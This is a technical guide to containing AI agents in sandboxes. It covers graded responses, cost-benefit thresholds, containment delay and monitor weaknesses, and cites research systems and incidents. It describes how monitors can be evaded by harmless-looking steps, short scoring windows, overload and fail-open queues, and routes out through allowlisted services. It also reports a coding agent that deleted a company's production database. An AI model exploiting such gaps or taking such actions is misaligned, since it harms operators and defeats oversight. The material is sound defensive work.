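| Cut network access | leaks and attacks on other machines | downloads and outside services | at once for new connections | restore the allowlist |
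| Pause | everything the sandbox does | the whole task | almost at once | resume, and reopen any lost connections |
| Move to an isolated copy | effects on real systems | live work, though the agent keeps running | once the copy has started | check the results and return to the live system |
| Terminate | everything the sandbox does | the whole task and any unsaved work | almost at once | restart from saved state |

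The responses become stricter down the table, but the operator does not have to try them in order. The best response depends on the kind of harm the operator suspects as well as its probability. For example, making tools read-only can prevent a deletion but not a leak. Cutting network access can prevent a leak, but the agent can still delete local files.

Slowing a workload gives people more time to react. Sandlock does this by repeatedly stopping and resuming a program, so one with a 25% allowance runs about a quarter of the time. Limiting the number of tool calls has a similar effect. However, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rate limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. For example, an agent can send a password in one request.

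*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes requiring approval for irreversible actions as a practical safeguard in high-stakes work, but one that adds cost and slows the service. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the agent may already have broken a rule before it asks for approval. An attacker can also lead an agent to the request through steps that each look harmless. Reviewers therefore need to see the earlier steps as well as the request.

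Restricting tools works best if the agent knows about the restriction, because otherwise it may keep calling tools that no longer work. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, a control layer that gives the agent a list of permitted tools and separately blocks the rest. For a summarising task, it permits only four tools. The agent's software reloads the list of blocked tools without a restart, so an operator could also restrict tools partway through a session.

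Some services accept a credential until it expires, so short lifetimes make revocation faster. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which withdraws each permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it ends. This leaves fewer permissions to revoke when an alarm occurs.

Cutting a container's network access stops the agent if the agent loop runs inside the container, because the loop can no longer reach the model. If the loop runs outside, the agent can keep working with local files.

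Terminating a container affects only the sandbox. Jobs the agent has already submitted elsewhere keep running, and stolen credentials still work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore lists several measures for an immediate stop: revoking credentials, blocking egress, freezing queues of pending work and terminating containers. An operator will often need more than one.

### What the operator can tighten during a run

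| Setting | Can the operator change it during the run? |
|---|---|
| Processor and memory limits | Yes |
| Egress rules that a proxy or the network enforces | Yes |
| Tools behind a gateway | Yes |
| Credentials | Yes, at the service that accepts them |
| File access | Only if the sandbox supports it, as Sandlock does |
| System-call filter | Not normally from outside the process |
| Superuser privileges and other pod security settings | No, this needs a replacement pod |
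| Isolation runtime | No, this needs a replacement pod |

Lowering a running pod's memory limit is riskier than lowering its processor limit, because it may kill the agent's programs instead of slowing them.

Controls outside the pod are easier to change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a Kubernetes design that gives the agent no direct route to the system that controls the cluster. Every change the agent requests passes through a gateway, where the operator can restrict the agent's tools without touching its container. Egress rules also apply from outside the container, but open connections may survive a rule change unless the operator closes them.

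Sandlock can tighten file and network access during a run because its supervisor is attached before the program starts. The operator writes a function that watches the program's system calls and can withdraw access in response. For example, installing software packages requires the network, but testing them usually does not. When the test program starts, the function can recognise it by name and remove network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile program can change its name, so the function should use the name only to decide when to tighten access and rely on the loss of network access for protection.

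System-call filters are harder to add once a container is running, because the standard Linux mechanism lets a process install a filter only for itself. *Survivor* (Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that restores compromised Linux services and then reduces their privileges. To add a filter, the system has to make each restored process load the filter before resuming. Most operators would find it easier to start a replacement container with the stricter filter.

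The isolation runtime determines whether a pod uses an ordinary container, gVisor or a virtual machine. Podala Narasimha's example sets it in the template from which Kubernetes creates the pod. To move a suspicious agent from an ordinary container to gVisor, the operator has to start a new pod, copy the agent's files and restart its programs, because programs running on one kernel generally can't continue on another.

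A warm pool of strongly isolated sandboxes would shorten the wait, and the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox includes such pools. But an operator who expects to need a stronger runtime during many runs should probably use that runtime from the start.

### Comparing several responses

When several responses are available, the operator can extend the threshold for a single response by calculating the net benefit of each:

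**net benefit = p × e × h − c**

As before, *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *h* the possible harm, *e* the share of that harm the response prevents and *c* the cost of the response. The operator chooses the response with the largest net benefit, or does nothing if every response would have a negative net benefit.

In the next table, the possible harm is $50,000 and the costs and effectiveness are invented. The last three columns show the net benefit at three probabilities.

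| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | *p* = 0.9% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More recording | $1 | 10% | $44 | $499 | $2,299 |
| Tool restriction | $100 | 60% | **$170** | $2,900 | $13,700 |
| Isolation | $400 | 95% | $28 | **$4,350** | $21,450 |
| Termination | $1,000 | 99% | −$555 | $3,950 | **$21,770** |

Tool restriction is the best response when an alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real, isolation at 10% and termination at 46%. In the earlier example of a million actions, the chance was 0.9% for an alarm from the monitor alone and 46% after a second check. The operator could therefore restrict the agent's tools after the first alarm, then terminate the agent or restore its tools when the second check finishes.

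In that example, restricting tools after every first alarm would cost about $101,000 and prevent $270,000 of harm, but terminating the agent each time would cost more than it saved.

A stricter response becomes better than a milder one when:

**p > extra cost ÷ (extra share of harm prevented × h)**

Termination costs $600 more than isolation and prevents another 4% of the $50,000 harm, which is $2,000, so it is better than isolation only when the probability exceeds 30%. By the same calculation, more recording is best from 0.02% to 0.4%, tool restriction from 0.4% to 1.7%, and isolation from 1.7% to 30%. If termination were the only possible response, it would be worthwhile above 2.0%.

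Small differences in effectiveness can shift these boundaries. If isolation prevented 97% of the harm instead of 95%, it would be the best choice up to a 60% chance of harm, but few operators can estimate effectiveness that precisely. If termination cost more than $2,400, perhaps because it would destroy a week's work, isolation would be better even if harm were certain. When two responses have similar net benefits, it makes sense to choose the one that is easier to reverse.

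An operator can also combine responses, for instance by making tools read-only and cutting network access. The operator should estimate their combined effect directly, because adding the separate effects could count the same prevented harm twice.

### Earlier work on cost-sensitive responses

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers compared the cost of a response with the damage it would prevent. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) assigned relative costs to different network attacks. Gaining superuser access from another machine had a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60, so it was worth a response. A simple probe of the network had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the system should only log it.

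Lee and colleagues included a penalty for disrupting legitimate work in a detector's total cost. But in their rule for acting on an individual alarm, they assumed that the alarm was correct and that the attack would do its full damage. The net-benefit formula also accounts for the chance that the alarm is false and the share of harm that the response would fail to prevent.

Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) proposed choosing the response with the greatest benefit and deploying it pre-emptively. Their method also adjusts later choices based on which responses have succeeded or failed. In *On Evaluation of Response Cost*, Stakhanova, Strasburg and colleagues (2008) proposed a consistent way to estimate response costs on different systems and tested it in simulation.

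Chevalier and colleagues assumed reliable money values would be unavailable, so Survivor uses ratings from "none" to "critical". It first discards any response that would disable a core function of the service. It also discards a response if another is better on effectiveness or cost and no worse on the other. It then scores the rest, giving more weight to effectiveness when the risk is high and to cost when the risk is low.

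They tested this with ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, on Gitea, a code-hosting service. Three responses remained after the first two steps. The scores below are calculated from the published ratings and formula.

| Response | Effectiveness | Cost | Score at high risk | Score at low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make almost all files read-only | very high | high | **0.76** | 0.41 |
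| Make all code repositories read-only | moderate | moderate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Make only important repositories read-only | low | low | 0.38 | **0.58** |

When the detector correctly rated the attack as very likely, Survivor made almost all files read-only. This prevented reinfection, and users could still log in and copy code but not upload changes. When the detector rated a real attack as very unlikely, Survivor protected only the important repositories, and the ransomware encrypted many of the others. When the alarm was false, the same mild response left most of the service working.

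Survivor's example risk table treats every very unlikely attack as low risk, however serious the harm. This would be a mistake for an agent that could cause a $5 million loss, because with the costs and effectiveness in the earlier example, isolation would be better than tool restriction at any attack probability above about 0.017%.

### MI9's four levels

MI9, the supervision framework that uses the Agency-Risk Index to assign agents to tiers, has four levels of containment:

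- Monitoring keeps the agent running but collects more information and requires human review of high-risk decisions.
- Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and changes of goal until a person has reviewed them.
- Tool restriction withdraws categories of tools and provides safer substitutes where possible, such as read-only access.
- Execution isolation moves the agent to an environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results.

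Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain. They warn that a sudden stop can leave a trading agent's investments unprotected or its work half finished. Planning intervention avoids this problem, but it would be a poor response to a suspected leak because the current task may itself be harmful.

MI9 chooses a level according to the agent's tier, the violation and the context. In an example for an investment bank, it monitors a top-tier trading agent more closely if the agent departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, removes its access to tools if it attempts a trade it has no permission to make, and isolates it if its position exceeds 150% of the permitted size. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds, and the net-benefit calculation is one way to do so.

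Restricting an agent achieves little if the agent can pass the work to a subagent it has started. MI9 therefore records which agents start which subagents. When MI9 restricts a parent agent, it can withdraw the same permissions from the parent's subagents. When a subagent breaks a rule, MI9 can monitor the parent more closely. MI9 can also restrict a group of agents whose combined actions break a rule, even if no single agent breaks one.

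Extending a restriction to subagents makes false alarms more expensive. If restricting each agent cost $100, restricting a parent and nine subagents would cost $1,000. If this prevented 60% of a $50,000 harm, it would be worthwhile when the probability of that harm was above 3.3%. Restricting the parent alone would be worthwhile above 0.33%, if it prevented the same share of the harm.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, while two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. These figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in practice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and judged logs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the evaluation did not include a production service. Only nine scenarios were classed as privilege escalation, so the results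 provide little evidence about container escapes.

MI9 blocked 57.8% of attempted violations, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for the other two systems. The blocking rate is more useful than the detection rate for choosing a response, because detecting a violation after it has finished does not prevent it.

The reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% is also easy to misread because Wang and colleagues divided false alarms by total detections, not by harmless events. If a monitor makes 1,000 detections and ten are false, its rate by this method is 1%. Its false-alarm rate among harmless events would be 0.001% if it had examined a million of them, but 5% if it had examined 200.

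MI9's measure also depends on how common attacks are. They made up 65% of the scenarios, probably far more than in a real fleet, so the reported figure can't replace the false-alarm rate in the base-rate calculation.

### Keeping responses stable

The estimated risk will change as the agent works, and reacting to every small change can disrupt the service. Suppose the operator isolates an agent whenever the estimate rises above 1.7% and releases it whenever the estimate falls below that. If the estimate moves back and forth between 1.6% and 1.8%, the agent could enter isolation ten times, at a cost of $400 each time. The operator can avoid this by releasing the agent only when the estimate falls below a lower threshold, such as 0.8%.

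Keeping a restriction in place for a minimum period gives slower checks time to finish. It also helps because a restricted agent has fewer opportunities to do anything suspicious, so its risk estimate may fall even though the danger remains. For example, a restriction based only on ClawSentry's session score could end after five quiet minutes, even if nobody had found the cause of the alarm.

Relaxing a restriction should require better evidence than tightening it, because keeping one too long usually wastes time, while lifting one too early may allow permanent harm. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a system that checks tool calls against a policy. Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but requires separate approval to widen them.

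*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text its model processes. It sets a threshold for each count that 95% of past harmless runs of similar tasks stayed below. When the agent would exceed a threshold, RATION interrupts it mildly by holding the call and prompting it to reconsider. RATION then raises that threshold by half to avoid repeatedly interrupting the agent at the same point.

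Raising the threshold each time an agent exceeds it limits the disruption from false alarms, but three increases would take a threshold of 20 calls to 67.5. This may be reasonable when the response is a request to reconsider, but it would be a dangerous way to end a stricter response such as isolation. On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and on the other three it reduced them to at most 1.4%. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show whether raising the threshold helped.

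Strict responses are less disruptive if the operator has saved the agent's work. Survivor regularly saves a service's files and memory and, after an alarm, restores the last copy made before the first sign of attack. Saving took less than 300 milliseconds on average and lost no connections. Restoring took less than 325 milliseconds but dropped every connection.

Chevalier and colleagues tested ordinary services, such as web servers and databases, not agents. Recording which files had changed slowed two tasks that a coding agent may also perform. It added only 1.1% to the time to build the Linux kernel, but 23.7% to the time to unpack its source code, which involves writing many small files.

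Restoring an agent can also restore the cause of the problem. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that blocking a harmful action does not repair the saved memory or rule that led to it. The agent may then try the same thing in a later session. Before relaxing a restriction, the operator should look for the cause in the agent's memory, files and add-ons, remove it, and test the agent again.

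Restrictions should survive a restart. Chevalier and colleagues criticise an earlier recovery system, SHELF, for lifting its quarantine as soon as it restores a machine, which allows the attacker to return. Survivor applies its restrictions after restoring a service but before letting it run. On Kubernetes, the operator should put the restriction in the pod's template or in a policy outside the pod. If the operator changes only the running pod, Kubernetes may replace it with an unrestricted one.

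A fleet-wide stop needs a named person with the authority to order it, and a deputy for when that person is away. Stopping 1,000 agents at $1,000 each costs $1 million, which can't be worthwhile if the alarm concerns one agent that could do $50,000 of harm. If a shared flaw could cause that much harm through every agent, the possible loss is $50 million, and a stop that prevents 99% of it is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is at least about 2.0%. The decision therefore depends on whether the agents share the flaw, which monitoring one agent may not reveal.

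Google Cloud's instructions for a high-severity alert about a possible agent escape involve much manual work. The responder reviews the alert's details, looks for related alerts, and checks the agent's settings and logs. The operator can restrict the suspected agent automatically during this review. The person responsible for a wider stop should know in advance what evidence would justify one and should practise carrying it out.

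### Actions that need a fixed prohibition

A graduated response works only if the operator can act before most of the harm occurs. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, can cause permanent, unacceptable harm in a single step. The operator should prohibit these from the start, whatever the current risk estimate. The same applies to changes that would weaken the response itself, such as an agent giving itself more permissions, switching off its monitor or erasing its logs.

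RATION separates fixed rules from adjustable thresholds. The fixed rules block an email to anyone other than the person the user named, and any tool not permitted for that kind of task. The adjustable thresholds cover actions that become harmful when repeated. For example, restarting a service once may be a normal repair, but an attacker could keep the service unavailable by making the agent restart it repeatedly.

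Podala Narasimha gives an example of fixed prohibitions for agents that manage a Kubernetes cluster. The agents may not delete workloads, reduce a workload to zero running copies, or change workloads in the parts of the cluster that control it or contain the agents. Kubernetes itself enforces these rules, so they still apply if an agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway. The rules also fail closed, meaning Kubernetes rejects any request it cannot check.

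A fixed prohibition should be narrow because it can block legitimate work. Banning all writes would make most coding agents useless, but banning agents from changing their own permissions would interfere with few tasks. Legitimate exceptions need a process that the agent does not control. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent that needs to delete a workload proposes the change in the project's files, where a person can review it before it takes effect.

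## When the response is late or the risk is misjudged

A risk-matched design can fail even when every part works as intended. The restriction may take effect after the harm, or the risk estimate may be too low because it omits a factor. The service can keep running normally in either case, so operators need to look for these failures.

### Containment delay

Containment delay is the time from the first harmful action to the moment a restriction takes effect. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds, detection takes 30 seconds and isolation takes another 10. The agent completes 20 actions in that time. A response can prevent serious harm only if:

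**detection time + decision time + enforcement time < time from the first harmful action to serious harm**

If the decision is automatic and almost instant, the delay here is 40 seconds. Isolation is fast enough only if causing serious harm would take more than 20 further actions.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent. The operator should measure both under realistic load, with other agents running. Comparing averages would be a mistake, because a response that is usually fast enough may be too slow on a busy day.

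When harm builds up gradually, a late response still prevents some of it. Suppose an agent is leaking 50,000 records worth $50,000 in total, and it sends 1,000 records every two seconds, one batch per action. If the response takes 40 seconds, 20,000 records leak and the response prevents 60% of the harm. Cutting the delay to 10 seconds would raise that to 90%. If 10% of alarms are real, the faster response prevents another $1,500 of harm per alarm on average, which is the most the operator could justify spending per alarm on the extra speed.

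An irreversible action can cause all its harm at once, so a response that begins afterwards is too late to prevent it. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, describes a Cursor agent that deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to its cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* cautions that some details come from the agent's own account, and adds that the company eventually recovered the data. If the account is right, even a one-second containment delay would have been too long. The operator needed a check that had to finish before the deletion could run, or a credential that could not delete the database at all.

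Operators can detect excessive delay by recording when the first harmful action occurred, when the alarm sounded and when the restriction took effect. A large number of actions between the alarm and the restriction also indicates delay. Some monitors work too slowly to stop the session they are reviewing. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. Such reviews still help investigators and may protect later sessions.

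The most direct remedy is to make irreversible actions wait for a check, which adds little average delay if such actions are rare. Slowing the agent also helps. In 40 seconds, an agent limited to one action every ten seconds completes four actions instead of 20 actions, but a long task may take five times as long.

Acting before the agent reads harmful material can also be more effective than warning it afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on 60 cases with malicious add-on packages, comparing three responses to a suspicious package. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when ClawSentry refused the package, 10.5% when it gave the agent feedback during the run, and 24.6% when it only attached a warning. The difference between refusal and feedback is about one case, but the warning was clearly less effective. The agent completed 18.6% of the legitimate tasks after a refusal and 21.1%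 after a warning.

A blocking check must apply to the same action the agent then carries out. Rashidi records a flaw in Claude Code, since corrected, that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, even though a check existed. Operators can reduce this risk by enforcing the decision where the action takes effect and repeating the check if the action's details change. Repeated checks add delay, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions with serious consequences.

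### Harmless steps that add up

A monitor can score each action correctly and still misjudge the risk of the actions combined. For example, reading a customer file and sending a report to an outside address may each be part of an agent's task, but together they may leak customer data. A monitor that scores each action separately can miss this because, when it checks the report, it has no record that the agent read the file.

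A short scoring window causes the same problem. An agent might read sensitive records, wait ten minutes for a build to finish and then contact an unfamiliar address. If the session score covers only the last five minutes, as ClawSentry's did in its tests, reading the records no longer affects the score, even though the agent still has them.

The operator can find these gaps by reviewing finished sessions with their full history. If the operator then finds harm in sessions that the live monitor passed, the monitor is probably missing context.

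The remedy is to keep totals and important facts for the whole session. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that examines an agent's planned tool calls, and added a record of the sensitive items the agent had accessed, the permissions it had used, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total spending. Without this record, the monitor caught none of the critical steps in 95 harmful sessions. With it, the monitor caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions.

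The result is less conclusive than it looks because Hossain and colleagues wrote the sessions themselves. With only 25 harmless sessions, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. Still, the test shows how much a monitor can miss without a small amount of memory.

Du and colleagues measured the effect of limits on totals separately from RATION's other rules. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks called AgentDyn, checking individual actions against the user's request left 22.4% of attacks successful. Adding limits on totals, such as the number of emails the user wanted sent, reduced this to 9.1%. A list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%, and thresholds based on past sessions reduced it to 1.4%. The thresholds did not reduce successful attacks on a set of telecom tasks, however.

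The thresholds may also have interrupted useful work. When Du and colleagues added them, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed in the absence of an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, although the difference is within the margin of error. If new sessions resemble those used to set RATION's three 95% thresholds, between 5% and 15% of harmless sessions will cross at least one. That rate is acceptable if crossing a threshold triggers a prompt to reconsider, but far too high if it triggers termination.

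Keeping counts requires little processing. The complete RATION system used 33% more model tokens (the units of text that models process) than an undefended agent on the telecom tasks, but the extra model calls came from preparing the rules before each task. The monitoring itself used no model. The greater difficulty is that long tasks have higher totals. Operators should therefore compare a session with similar tasks, and keep facts such as "this agent has read customer data" until the session ends. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses such facts to check an action just before it takes effect, including whether protected data has reached a restricted destination through another agent.

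### Many agents below the threshold

A fleet can cause serious harm even if no single agent crosses a threshold. Suppose the operator allows each agent to send 50 MB to a new address before an alarm goes off. If 500 agents each send 20 MB to the same address, 10 GB leaves the service without triggering the alarm. This could happen without any cooperation between the agents if they all installed the same faulty package or read the same malicious document.

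The visible sign is an unusual number of events involving a resource the agents share, such as a destination, credential, package or storage service. Raftari recommends looking across runs for agents that exchange information or converge on the same outside target, as agents did before the Hugging Face breach. The operator can count the events for each shared resource and compare the count with its normal range at that time of day.

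*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) provides a benchmark for this kind of detection. Its 26 attack scenarios contain 109 harmful messages among about 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain no attack. More than half the scenarios spread their messages across at least three stages of an attack. A monitor that examines one session at a time can raise false alarms on the harmless sessions and still miss the connection between the harmful ones.

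Combining weak signals improves detection but gives reviewers more alarms to handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested detection methods on groups of three faint anomalies that affected the same person or service a few hours apart. Fixed attack signatures detected 25% of the groups. Giving rare events more weight and adding them together detected 70%, with 30 false alarms a day. The best method detected 88% but raised hundreds a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the weighted method detected 37% and the signatures detected none. An operator whose reviewers can investigate ten alarms a day should plan around 37% detection, or handle the additional alarms with a low-overhead automatic response.

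Fleet-wide monitoring can also delay containment by up to ten seconds if each machine reports its totals every ten seconds. Reporting every second shortens the delay but sends ten times as many messages. The operator can usually let ordinary actions proceed without checking the totals and make only high-consequence actions wait for a fresh count.

When an alarm covers the whole fleet, restricting the shared resource is often better than stopping every agent. In the example, blocking the suspicious address would interrupt only the work that needs it, rather than all 500 agents, most of which may have done nothing wrong.

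### Assessments that go out of date

An operator may assess a workload correctly and then change it. A reporting agent that could only read public data might gain access to a customer database but keep the same name and container and still start at the lowest tier. The PocketOS agent reportedly used a credential that the company had not realised could delete the database. An assessment based on the access the company thought the agent had would have underestimated the possible loss.

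Agents can also change the conditions under which a risk was assessed. Chen and colleagues point out that information can be harmless in a single conversation but unsafe when an agent saves it to memory, and more dangerous still when it becomes a rule for future work. Each change gives the information more lasting influence, so a check made when it first arrived does not cover these later uses.

SandboxEscapeBench found that the ability to escape depends on the model, so a model upgrade can make every workload's risk assessment too low at once. The operator can detect outdated tiers by comparing the model, tools and permissions recorded in each assessment with those in use. A useful measure is the share of running workloads where any of these differ.

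Expiry dates force regular reviews, but they can leave changes unexamined for weeks. With a fixed 90-day review cycle, a change made at a random time goes unreviewed for 45 days on average. The operator should therefore also require a new assessment whenever the model, the tools or the permissions change. ClawSentry does this for add-on packages by linking each approval to the package's exact contents and the review policy, so a change to either requires a new decision.

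If each review takes two hours, reviewing 200 workloads every quarter takes 1,600 staff hours a year, close to a full-time job. Annual reviews for the lowest tier would reduce the burden, provided that changes in access still triggered a review.

Until the reassessment is complete, the operator can use a higher starting level. In the earlier example with a $100,000 loss, light containment cost $1,000 a month and the middle level $2,200, or $10,000 and $4,000 if escapes were ten times as likely. Let *q* be the chance that a new model makes escapes that much more likely. The middle level is cheaper when:

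**2,200 × (1 − q) + 4,000 × q < 1,000 × (1 − q) + 10,000 × q**

This holds when *q* is above about 17%. If the higher level proves unnecessary, a two-week test period costs about $560 more than light containment would have. The new level may also slow the service or block tools, so the operator should check it against the service-level objective first. If it requires a different isolation runtime, the operator can use that runtime for new runs and let existing runs finish on the old one.

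### Loosened thresholds and unseen misses

False alarms create pressure to loosen a monitor because their effects are easy to see. Users complain, tasks stop and reviewers spend time on harmless actions. A missed event may not be discovered until much later, if at all. RATION builds in some of this loosening by raising a threshold after each intervention.

Suppose a fleet takes 100,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises 50 false alarms a day. Each alarm triggers a tool restriction that costs $100 and, if the action is harmful, prevents 60% of the $50,000 harm. After complaints, the operator raises the alarm threshold. False alarms fall to ten a day, but the detection rate also falls, to 70%.

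| In a 30-day month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,500 | 300 |
| Cost of false alarms | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 3 | 9 |
| Harm prevented | $810,000 | $630,000 |

The operator saves $120,000 on false alarms but prevents $180,000 less harm. A report that covers only interruptions and completed tasks would show an improvement.

Narrow corrections can weaken a monitor too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for unapproved agents on company computers. It wrongly flagged ordinary programs as agents when a developer had set up access to a company AI service for the whole user account. A rule change removed this false alarm, but the detector also stopped marking some programs as connected to the service. According to the paper, the case that prompted the change was no longer a fair test of the detector.

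The warning sign is a threshold that changes repeatedly in one direction, with no new measurement of missed events. A long record without serious alarms is not enough to justify the change. OpenAI's internal monitor examined tens of millions of runs in five months and gave none of the real ones its highest severity rating. This could mean that no event that severe occurred or that the monitor missed one. Staged tests can help determine which.

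Reviews can also miss incidents when they leave out part of the record. Anthropic's first company-wide search for security incidents in its model evaluations missed one from January 2026. According to Raftari, the company discovered it only after examining sessions that the search had omitted. Operators should therefore report the share of sessions reviewed alongside the number of incidents found.

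Raftari proposes setting the thresholds for a review and for an automatic stop in advance, then testing them for unnecessary stops and missed events. The proposal is untested, but it would make it harder to loosen a threshold just to end complaints. When a harmless tool causes repeated alarms, the operator can make a limited exception for that tool, with an expiry date, and repeat the staged tests. This takes more staff time than raising the threshold for everything, and users may have to tolerate the false alarms for a few more days.

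### When requests outrun the checks

A monitor that keeps up under light load may fall behind when many agents are active. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds to judge a plan, so an operator who can run 60 checks at once can complete about 50 a second. If agents that normally request 40 checks a second request 60 for five minutes, a backlog of about 3,000 checks will build up.

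The queue grows by ten checks a second and reaches 3,000. The last request waits 60 seconds before its check begins, which is longer than the containment delay in the earlier example. When demand returns to 40 a second, the queue takes another five minutes to clear. The queue would grow more slowly if agents stopped making requests while they waited, but they would also complete less work.

If the monitor fails open, the 3,000 excess actions, about one in six during the peak, run unchecked. If it fails closed, the system delays or refuses them, and even a short peak can cause thousands of delays. The operator can limit both risk and delay by blocking only high-consequence actions, such as deletions, payments and changes to permissions.

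These go to the front of the queue. If they make up 10% of actions, or six a second at the peak, they use only a small part of the monitor's capacity. Other actions proceed under the basic rules while their checks wait in the queue.

| Policy during the five-minute peak | Effect on the service | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | waits of up to 60 seconds, plus the check | every action gets a check first |
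| Fail open | no added queue | 3,000 actions get no check |
| Block only high-consequence actions | these actions wait about 1.2 seconds | other checks start up to about 70 seconds late |

The mixed policy depends on classifying actions correctly. If the operator treats a permanent deletion as an ordinary file change, the agent may finish the deletion before the check begins. High-consequence actions should be blocked if their own queue grows too long. ClawSentry similarly blocks actions that need language-model review when that review is unavailable, while the decisions of its basic rules remain in force.

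A faster but less accurate check can replace the slow one during a peak. NEXUS took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per plan on one processor core, but it was less accurate than GPT-4o on 200 difficult plans. It interrupted 16 of the 35 plans it should have allowed and allowed six of the 71 it should have blocked. Using it alone would prevent a queue but could interrupt a lot of legitimate work. It is better suited to choosing which actions need the slower check.

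Operators can detect overload from the age of the oldest waiting check and the share of actions that ran without a check. They also need an alarm for a monitor that has stopped receiving data, because it raises no alerts, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. Handling the full peak without a queue would require 72 simultaneous checks instead of 60, and the extra 20% capacity would often be idle.

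### Testing detection and timing

Before deployment, the operator should test the whole path from an agent's action to an effective restriction, because testing each monitor separately will not reveal a late response or a gap between systems.

| Test | What the operator does | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | replays complete recorded sessions with their original timing | long harmless tasks trigger restrictions, or known harmful sessions pass |
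| Marked test events | stages harmless imitations of dangerous actions | no alarm, or a restriction that takes effect too late |
| Delayed or missing signals | holds back a log for a minute, then disconnects it | no warning of the lost data, or unchecked high-consequence actions |
| Peak load | repeats the marked events at the busiest expected level | growing queues, skipped checks or a longer containment delay |

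The marked events can be the same staged attempts that the operator uses to measure a monitor's detection rate. The marker should let the testers find each event later without revealing to the monitor or its reviewers that the event is staged. Some events should take place within one session with long pauses between steps, to test whether session totals work, and others should involve several agents, to test whether fleet-wide signals work.

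Replaying recorded sessions lets an operator compare two thresholds on the same traffic, but a recorded agent cannot react to a restriction, so the operator also needs some live runs. Both kinds of test should run in an isolated environment with no route to real services.

Response time should be measured until the restriction takes effect, not until the control system reports success. The tester can check that the restriction is working by having the workload try a harmless request that should be blocked. If 60 independent trials all finish within the time limit, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of responses will be late under those conditions. Showing that fewer than 1% will be late, at the same confidence level, takes about 300 trials with no late responses.

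The operator must also decide in advance what counts as a missed event. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) studied agent sessions in Docker containers and scored its detectors by how reliably they ranked harmful sessions above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Counting sessions where the agent used malicious material without visible harm changed the scores by −0.045 to +0.010. When the study also counted sessions where the agent loaded such material but never used it, the scores fell by 0.081 to 0.179. An operator who wants to stop harmful actions can reasonably leave unused material out of the detection rate, but one who plans to reuse the container should count it because a later task may activate it.

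## When containment leaves a way out or disrupts the service

An operator can estimate the risk correctly, respond in time and still lose data through a route it opened on purpose. It can also contain an agent so strictly that it disrupts the service, for example by stopping the agent halfway through a payment. Adding more of the same protection solves neither problem and may make either one worse.

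### Permitted services as routes out

Blocking one route does little if the agent can use another. Suppose an agent with direct internet access has a 1% monthly chance of leaking data. The operator blocks direct access, which reduces the chance of a leak by that route to 0.1%. The agent still has to install software, so the operator permits a package service, which adds a separate 0.5% chance. The total falls only to about 0.6%. Making the block ten times as effective would reduce the total by just 15%, to 0.51%. If the package service carried a risk above about 0.9%, the changes would have increased the total risk.

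Data leaked from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own API because the egress allowlist permitted all traffic to the API's address. Cowork needed the API only for model calls, but the API also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had mistakenly treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations, each either safe to contact or not. It now thinks of each entry as granting the capabilities available at that address.

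To repair the flaw, Anthropic put a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that passes API requests only if they carry that session's credential. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. The repair keeps the connection that Cowork needs, but an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass a proxy running inside it.

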